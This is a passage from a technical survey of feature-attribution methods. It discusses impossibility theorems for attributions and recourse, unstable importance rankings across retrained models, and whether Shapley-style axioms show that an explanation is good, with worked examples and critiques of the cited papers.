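| Model | Income 0 | Income 1 | Income 2 | Income 3 | Attribution at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
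| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every efficient method gives income the same attribution in all three models, because each model's output is 1 higher than at the baseline. But a small raise would improve the applicant's score in model A, lower it in B and leave it unchanged in C.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this observation into a theorem about hypothesis tests. The user has a null hypothesis about how the model behaves near the input, such as "the output rises with income", and an alternative, such as "the output falls". A test is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its *specificity* is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Its *sensitivity* is the lowest probability of rejecting the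 null hypothesis among all models for which the alternative is true. A coin flip that ignores the attributions has a specificity and a sensitivity that add up to 1. The theorem is that, for any method with efficiency and linearity, no test can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. This follows from the usual linearity and dummy axioms. The theorem has two further conditions:

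- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline has some probability of taking values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in either of the two ways near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as large enough ReLU networks can.

The proof generalises the table. When a model is a sum of single-feature functions, efficiency and linearity make a feature's attribution equal to its function's value at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. We can set this average to any number by changing the function only outside the neighbourhood. We can therefore build one model that rises inside the neighbourhood and another that falls there, both with attributions of 0 for every feature. A test based only on the attributions must reject the null hypothesis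 with the same probability h for both models, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h.

Integrated Gradients and the marginal version of SHAP satisfy both efficiency and linearity, so the theorem does not make these properties incompatible. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) nevertheless describes the theorem as a proof that they "cannot coexist". The theorem also doesn't cover the conditional version of SHAP, which violates the dummy axiom.

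Specificity and sensitivity are worst cases, so the theorem does not establish how often attributions mislead on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues give one result about averages, for models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They show that the attribution at x = 1 has a different sign from the slope more than a quarter of the time. They require the baseline average of xⁿ to lie between ½ and 1, but their calculation also needs the baseline average of x to be 0. With a fixed baseline of 0.8 and n = 2, the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

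They also argue that the plain gradient succeeds where SHAP and Integrated Gradients fail, if the user asks only about small enough changes. This is true for each model separately, but how small the changes must be depends on the model, so their proposition can't use one neighbourhood for all models, as it does. For example, a constant function and 1000(z − x)² both have gradient 0 at x, although the second rises steeply on both sides. Limiting how fast slopes can change would make the claim true.

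#### The experiments

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. The first task was to predict from the attribution whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The second was to predict from the attribution whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, meaning it varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They tried 40 cut-offs for each task.

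SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Three local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model around the input). No method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which few users would ask about, so the tabular results are more relevant to decisions such as loans.

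An attribution of 1 for income correctly describes the comparison with an applicant who has no income, and a defender of SHAP could say SHAP was never meant to predict the effect of a small change. But people read attributions as predictions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' risk.

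#### Asking the model directly

Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and run the model on inputs chosen to test it. To find out whether an applicant's score would rise with income, one can change the income and look at the score. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features can act together. In their example, an auditor wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%, for a model whose output never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel. They calculate that roughly 20,000 random inputs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

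That figure is too optimistic if the inputs that reveal the effect are at the edge of the tested range. In the worst case they are in a corner, where only about one random input in ten million reveals the effect, and the auditor needs about 22 million inputs. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per pixel needs only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 inputs, and at least one of them is certain to reveal the effect. For a single pixel, three inputs are enough.

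### Recourse and sudden jumps

*Recourse* is a change that a person can make to get a better decision. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) shows that no attribution method, even one that gives up efficiency, can always point towards recourse without its attributions changing abruptly between similar people.

Recourse sensitivity is defined for a person at x who can move at most a distance δ and is satisfied with any point y whose utility u(x, y) is at least τ. For example, the utility could be the increase in a credit score. A method is *recourse sensitive* if, whenever a satisfactory point is within reach, the attribution vector points from x towards such a point. Its length doesn't matter, but it can be zero only if the person is already satisfied. If no satisfactory point is within reach, any attribution is allowed.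 Counterfactual methods that report the change to the nearest satisfactory point are always recourse sensitive.

The other requirement is *continuity*, meaning that a small enough change in x causes only a small change in the attribution. Suppose a model has one feature, with f(x) = x², and everyone wants to raise the output by at least 1 but can change x by at most 2. Increasing x by 2 raises the output by 4x + 4, which is enough if x ≥ −¾. By symmetry, decreasing x by 2 is enough if x ≤ ¾.

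```
x                     -2       -¾     0     ¾         2
moving left works     <=====================]
moving right works              [=====================>
attribution must be   negative    not zero    positive
```

A continuous attribution that is negative on the left and positive on the right must be zero somewhere in between. But everyone in between can be helped, so recourse sensitivity rules out zero there. So no method can be both recourse sensitive and continuous for this model.

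The theorem extends this argument to other goals and to any number of features. It assumes that utility depends only on the outputs f(x) and f(y), and that some change in output would satisfy a person who is not yet satisfied. It also assumes that people are allowed to move along some line segment longer than δ. Under these conditions, there is some continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The proof constructs a one-dimensional model of this kind and places it along the segment.

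Each method must then fail in one way or the other. For the function x², SmoothGrad gives 2x. This is continuous, but it is 0 at x = 0, where a person could move either way. The gradient methods failed in the same way on an image model that accepts a profile picture if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. They gave every pixel in one rejected picture 0, although a darker background would have got it accepted. Counterfactual methods fail on continuity instead. If a model refuses everyone inside a circle, people just to the left and right of its centre get opposite advice.

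#### When both properties are possible

Fokkema and colleagues prove that the nearest-point method is recourse sensitive and continuous if the model is continuous and the set of accepted inputs is *convex*. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A bank that requires an income above one threshold and debts below another has such a set. Each applicant then has a single nearest accepted point, which moves without jumps as their income and debts change. The convexity condition excludes many useful models, including the circle.

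With one feature, we can determine exactly which models allow both properties. If nobody is satisfied yet, we must be able to divide the people who can be helped into a group told to move left and a group told to move right. Each direction must work for everyone in its group, and neither group may contain a point on the other's boundary. The function x² fails this condition because everyone on the line can be helped, so the two groups would have to touch.

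Fokkema and colleagues argue that places where the nearest point is not unique matter even though they take up no volume in the unrestricted accept-or-refuse setting, because everyone close to such a place has a near neighbour with very different advice. They see more promise in explanations that return a set of directions. For x², the set would contain only "left" below −¾, both directions from −¾ to ¾, and only "right" above ¾. One option still appears or disappears at each boundary, but nobody's advice reverses. The counterfactual explainers in earlier sections already return sets, so the theorem constrains them only if they must choose one answer. When a choice is unavoidable, Fokkema and colleagues put recourse before continuity, which seems right because advice that varies smoothly is still useless if following it doesn't work.

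### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The theorems so far concern a single model. In practice, a bank may retrain its model every month, and training often involves random choices. Caraker and colleagues study rankings of features by their overall importance in a model and ask for three properties:

- *Faithful*: if the attributions of a model score feature j above feature k, the ranking for that model places j above k.
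- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that training could produce.
- *Total*: the ranking places one of any two features above the other. Caraker and colleagues call this complete.

The theorem assumes the *Rashomon property*, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The property holds if, for any two features j and k in a correlated group, j scores above k in one possible model and below k in another.

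No ranking can then be total, stable and faithful at once. A total ranking must place one of the two features above the other, say j above k, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But for a model that scores k higher, a faithful ranking must place k above j.

#### What the computer has checked

Caraker and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This core result needs only the definitions and the Rashomon property, and it follows from them almost immediately, so the substantive question is when the property holds.

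Symmetry is one reason equally accurate models can rank two features in opposite orders. Suppose features j and k are interchangeable in the data, and swapping the two inputs of any possible model gives another possible model. Swapping them in a model that scores j higher then gives an equally accurate model that scores k higher. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, both orders are equally likely, so each has a positive probability unless the features always tie. The published argument assumes that exact ties have probability zero, which Caraker and colleagues defend only informally. That assumption fails for Lasso, a linear method that, by their account, keeps one feature from a correlated group and gives the rest zero weight, so any two discarded features tie. The argument needs only the weaker assumption that ties are not certain.

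The importance ranking of two correlated features is unstable only if the features are also similarly important. In 50 models trained on breast cancer data, two measures of nucleus size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, swapped in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. Real loan data from Lending Club contained three correlated pairs, and none was unstable.

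The quantitative results in the Lean development need further assumptions about how models are trained. For boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, Caraker and colleagues assume that a feature's attribution is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and they assume a formula for these split counts when two features have correlation ρ. The computer check verifies only that, under these assumptions, the feature chosen first gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the attribution of the other. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.26, but the measured ratio of splits was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3.

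#### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues describe two families of methods that remain. Methods that explain a single model are faithful and total, but their rankings can change when the model is retrained. *Ensemble averaging* trains many models, averages each feature's attribution over them, and reports a tie between features it can't distinguish, so its rankings are stable but not total.

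Caraker and colleagues claim that no other family exists, but a ranking that always lists features alphabetically is stable and total. It belongs to neither family because it contradicts half of the models for equally important features. This ranking is a poor method, but it shows that the claim covers only methods worth using. Caraker and colleagues also exclude methods that return probabilities or confidence intervals.

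Averaging alone doesn't produce the ties. For two equally important features, the averages over 25 models will almost never be exactly equal, and another 25 models will reverse their order about half the time. Caraker and colleagues therefore test whether the average gap is large compared with its variation between models. If the true gap is Δ and its standard deviation between models is σ, the order of the averages over M models is wrong with a probability of roughly Φ(−Δ√M/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To reduce this to 5%, one needs

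M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ².

Their recommendation of at least 25 models is thus enough if the gap is at least about a third of its standard deviation. In one set of simulated data, 25 models reduced the rate of reversals within correlated groups to below 1%. For the two measures of the size of cell nuclei, the results were much worse:

| Models averaged | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | 44.8% | 43.8% | 45.2% | 29.8% | 0% |

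The formula gives about 120 models for this pair. The zero at 50 is probably an artefact, because only 50 models existed and any two averages over all of them are identical.

#### How common is the problem?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

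The survey presents 68% as a conservative lower bound on the share of datasets with unstable feature rankings, because 20 models can miss real instability. But a dataset counts as unstable if three of the 20 models disagree with the rest about the order of any one pair of features, and a dataset with many features has many pairs. A pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models would meet that threshold about 8% of the time. The pair may also consist of two features that hardly matter. The survey therefore shows that some instability is common, but not that 68% of datasets have unstable rankings of their most important features.

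In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, 43% of 6,602 refused loan applicants had a main reason for refusal that depended on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging attributions across the models would give a more stable reason, but it would describe what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the model used to refuse the applicant. A lender that must explain an actual refusal needs attributions for the model it used, and can use the average to warn that the order of salary and bonus is unreliable.

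## Does satisfying axioms show that an explanation is good?

Some researchers treat axioms as a test of validity. According to *RankSHAP* (2024), which applies Shapley values to models that rank search results, an attribution must satisfy axioms such as efficiency and symmetry to count as valid. Sarpong and Commey argue more modestly that axioms let people trace a disagreement between two methods to the assumption that causes it, and then debate that assumption.

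### Tracing a disagreement to an assumption

Sarpong and Commey compare 27 methods on nine axioms. The table gives some of their verdicts. "Partly" means the axiom holds only under further conditions. They call strong monotonicity "consistency".

| Method | Efficiency | Dummy | Implementation invariance | Consistency | Symmetry | Linearity | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
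| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Expected Gradients | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | partly |
| Full-gradient | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT differ on only one of the nine axioms, implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same explanation for any two networks that compute the same function. DeepLIFT, unlike Integrated Gradients, gave different explanations for two such networks. One can choose between the methods by asking whether an explanation should depend on how a network is built.

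The axioms don't always show why two methods disagree. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines drawn from the data, so the two methods can give different scores even though their rows in the table of axioms are identical. Sarpong and Commey therefore also ask which value function, baseline, path, perturbed inputs and rule for passing credit through the network each method uses. They advise checking that both methods explain the same output, comparing these choices and measuring approximation error before calling a disagreement substantive.

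Some of the verdicts are wrong or need conditions:

- The Shapley value violates dummy for models if the value function is conditional.
- The gradient satisfies symmetry. If two features have the same role and the same value, the output changes at the same rate with each.
- The full-gradient violates implementation invariance, as the two formulas for ReLU(x) showed.
- Integrated Gradients is continuous for smooth models but can jump for ReLU networks.

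Axioms also help researchers find new methods. Frye and colleagues arrived at asymmetric Shapley values by dropping symmetry, and axioms led Amgoud and Cooper to three types of counterfactual, which they present as new. But useless explainers, such as the one that never returns anything, can also satisfy axioms, so we need another standard to choose among the methods found this way.

### Does additivity mean anything for an explanation?

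Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that additivity has no clear meaning for feature importance, because adding two games is not especially meaningful in this setting. They cite the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient".

They accept that the Shapley value makes sense for a linear model with independent features, where each feature gets its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is absent, the expected output is 0, so each feature gets 1/d of the output, whatever its value. For two features with values 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each gets 50. But raising the first feature by 1 would add 100 to the output,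 while raising the second by 1 would add 1.

The example is correct, but the equal split follows from symmetry and efficiency alone, not additivity, because all the features have the same role in this game. The difference between 1 and 100 disappears earlier, when the value function turns the model into a game.

Additivity also has a clear meaning in some applications. If a model adds up the outputs of many decision trees, additivity lets us explain each tree separately and add the results. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) gives another example, in which the scores measure how much each feature improves a model's predictions. Each feature's score on two datasets combined is then the sum of its scores on each, if we use the same models on both datasets and add the prediction errors instead of averaging them. Those who still reject additivity can use Young's theorem, which derives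 the Shapley value without assuming it.

*Feature Importance* (2023) instead questions efficiency, asking why importance should add up at all when features interact. Kumar and colleagues' analysis of copied features shows one problem with requiring a fixed total. Suppose features A and B matter only in combination and together raise the output by 1, so each gets ½. If the data also contain C, an exact copy of B, the conditional version gives ⅔ to A and ⅙ each to B and C. The model's outputs on real inputs are the same, and each set of scores satisfies all four Shapley axioms for its own game. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for A just because one left out a redundant column.

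### When the purpose is to select features

Shapley values are also a popular way to decide which features a model should keep. In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use small invented games to show that the axioms can lead to poor choices. In one example, a redundant feature ranks above the useful ones.

A simple prediction problem has the same flaw. Suppose features 2 and 3 are independent coin flips, and the outcome is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Feature 1 is a sensor reading that matches the outcome 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the coin flips. The best possible accuracy with each set of features is:

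| Features available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none, {2} or {3} | 50% |
| {1}, {1, 2} or {1, 3} | 90% |
| {2, 3} or {1, 2, 3} | 100% |

We measure a coalition's worth by how many percentage points its accuracy is above 50%. Feature 1 adds 40 points in every order except the two in which it comes last, so its Shapley value is 40 × 4/6 = 26⅔. Features 2 and 3 get 11⅔ each. Keeping the two highest-ranked features would mean keeping feature 1 and one of the others, which gives 90% accuracy. Features 2 and 3 together give 100%, with or without feature 1.

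The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this, because feature 1 does help when one of the others is missing. *Feature Importance* questions why the axioms should refer to every possible subset of features. We could instead measure how much accuracy falls when we remove one feature from the full set. This gives 0, 10 and 10, which ranks the features correctly here. But if two useful features were exact copies, both would get 0, and we might discard both. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also warns that Shapley values based on predictive performance can give credit to irrelevant features, which undermines their use for feature selection.

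Feature selection methods need their own axioms because they return a set of features instead of dividing a total among them. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) states three axioms for methods that look for the best set. If two features make identical contributions and a best set contains only one of them, swapping them must give another best set. If a feature never contributes anything, some best set must leave it out. If every feature makes the same contributions in two games, the same sets must be best in both. These axioms resemble those for the Shapley value, but they do not determine a unique method.

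### How much choice do the axioms leave?

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that efficiency, dummy and linearity, together with a continuity condition, force every attribution close to gradient times input when the model is nearly linear. With features between 0 and 1, the bound is

‖φ(x, f) − ∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x′)‖ ≤ L·d·M/2.

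Here ⊙ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature, d is the number of features, and M is the model's greatest curvature, measured by its second derivatives. L is the constant in the continuity condition, which requires two models' attributions to differ by at most Lε if their outputs never differ by more than ε.

The proof splits the model into a linear approximation at x and a remainder:

1. Dummy and efficiency fix the attributions for any model that uses a single feature. By linearity, they also fix them for the linear approximation, where feature i gets its slope times xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
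2. By Taylor's theorem, the remainder is at most dM/2 anywhere in the input space.
3. By the continuity condition, the attributions for the remainder have length at most L times this number.

If the model is linear, M is 0 and all such methods agree. This seems desirable, since few people would want another answer for a linear model. For curved models, the bound can be very loose. For example, for x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), gradient times input gives (1, 2) and Baseline Shapley gives (½, ½), which are about 1.6 apart. For Baseline Shapley L is 2, and M is about 3.24, so the bound is about 6.5, although the output is only 1.

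The theorem also covers fewer methods than Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest, because Integrated Gradients violates the continuity condition. The function ε·sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds ε in size, but at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) its Integrated Gradients attributions are (εk, −εk), which grow without limit as k increases. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose extending the result to ReLU networks by smoothing their kinks, but the curvature at the kinks and the bound both grow without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original.

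#### Building attributions from rectangles

Their alternative drops efficiency and dummy but keeps linearity and a weaker continuity condition. It starts with the simplest models, *indicator functions*, which output 1 inside a region and 0 outside. Suppose the region is a rectangle where feature 1 lies between a and b and feature 2 lies between c and d. Feature 1 gets a score of d − c, the width of feature 2's range, if it is inside its own range, and 0 otherwise. They reason that if feature 2's range is wide, almost every input meets the condition on feature 2, so the condition on feature 1 matters more. Feature 2 gets b − a or 0 by the same rule.

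Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many small rectangles multiplied by their heights. Adding up the attributions and making the rectangles smaller gives

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(z, x₂) dz.

Each feature's score is therefore the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other varies evenly between 0 and 1. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), the scores are ⅓ for x₁ and ½ for x₂.

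Other starting attributions for rectangles lead to other methods. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that every method that satisfies linearity and their continuity condition is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, where the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. Choosing a method therefore means choosing the weights for each feature and input.

This construction can give a nonzero score to a feature the model doesn't use. For the model f = x₂, feature 1 gets ½, because the average output is ½. We can fix this by subtracting the model's overall average from every score, which stays within the framework because weights can be negative. Baseline Shapley also belongs to the framework, because it combines the outputs at a few points with positive and negative weights. The framework is therefore better seen as a larger family of methods than as an alternative to the axioms, and choosing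 a method from it still requires a standard of quality.

High recall, a standard that Taimeskhanov and Garreau try, doesn't show that an explanation is good either. Recall is the share of a linear model's important features that score above a threshold, so a method that gives every feature the same high score has perfect recall.

### Measuring degrees of compliance

A proof that a method satisfies an axiom applies to the method's exact formula, but users usually run software that approximates it. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that several methods based on axioms break them in practice. Measuring how badly an explanation violates an axiom can therefore be useful.

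Sarpong and Commey describe one measure that can do this, *infidelity*, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. If the only change is from the input back to the baseline, infidelity measures the violation of efficiency. For x₁x₂² at (1, 1), gradient times input predicts a change of 3, but the actual change is 1, so the infidelity is 4. The attributions (½, ½), (⅓, ⅔) and (0, 1) all have an infidelity of 0, so this version of infidelity can detect a violation of efficiency but can't distinguish between methods that satisfy it.

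Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose new stability axioms and score methods on them. The axioms require explanations to change little when someone adds noise to the input, duplicates a feature, trains the model further or slightly shifts the data. The reliability score is 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after such a change. For an image classifier, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 for noise and for further training, but 0.81 for duplicated features.

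These axioms are less precise than the earlier ones. No explainer could violate the first axiom as written, because it assumes that explanations vary smoothly with the input and concludes that small changes have small effects. The score can also depend on the scale of the attributions. With ordinary distance, dividing all attributions by 100 would raise a score of 0.21 to 0.96 without making the explanations more informative.

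Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that an explainer that always returns the same vector gets a perfect score. They tested how well each method's top-ranked features predicted the outcome. The constant explainer's features explained none of the variation, while those ranked highest by gradient times input explained 87%, even though that method scored only 0.21 for stability over time. They conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their results cast doubt on the claim that it is necessary, since the least stable method in this comparison was the most useful.

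### Do people do better with these explanations?

Sarpong and Commey report that studies with real tasks and expert users remain rare, although they are often the most relevant to decisions. Kumar and colleagues discuss four earlier studies of how people use explanations and simple models, and the results are not encouraging:

- Weerts and colleagues (2019) tested SHAP with users and found no evidence that it helped them judge whether predictions were correct.
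- Kaur and colleagues (2020) found that many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP and similar tools showed, but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use.
- Passi and Jackson (2018) observed a corporate team whose managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions.
- Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) found that people could better predict the output of a transparent model with few features, but were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

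This evidence counts against assuming that a method that satisfies good axioms will help its users. It doesn't show that the axioms are useless, because none of these studies compared explanations that satisfy an axiom with similar ones that violate it. The last study concerned transparent models, and the managers could have made the same mistake with any list of important features.

A more direct experiment would give two groups of loan officers attributions for the same decisions, with only one group's attributions satisfying efficiency, and compare how many of the model's errors each group found. The result might differ for another task, such as advising applicants, which supports Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the task before choosing a method.
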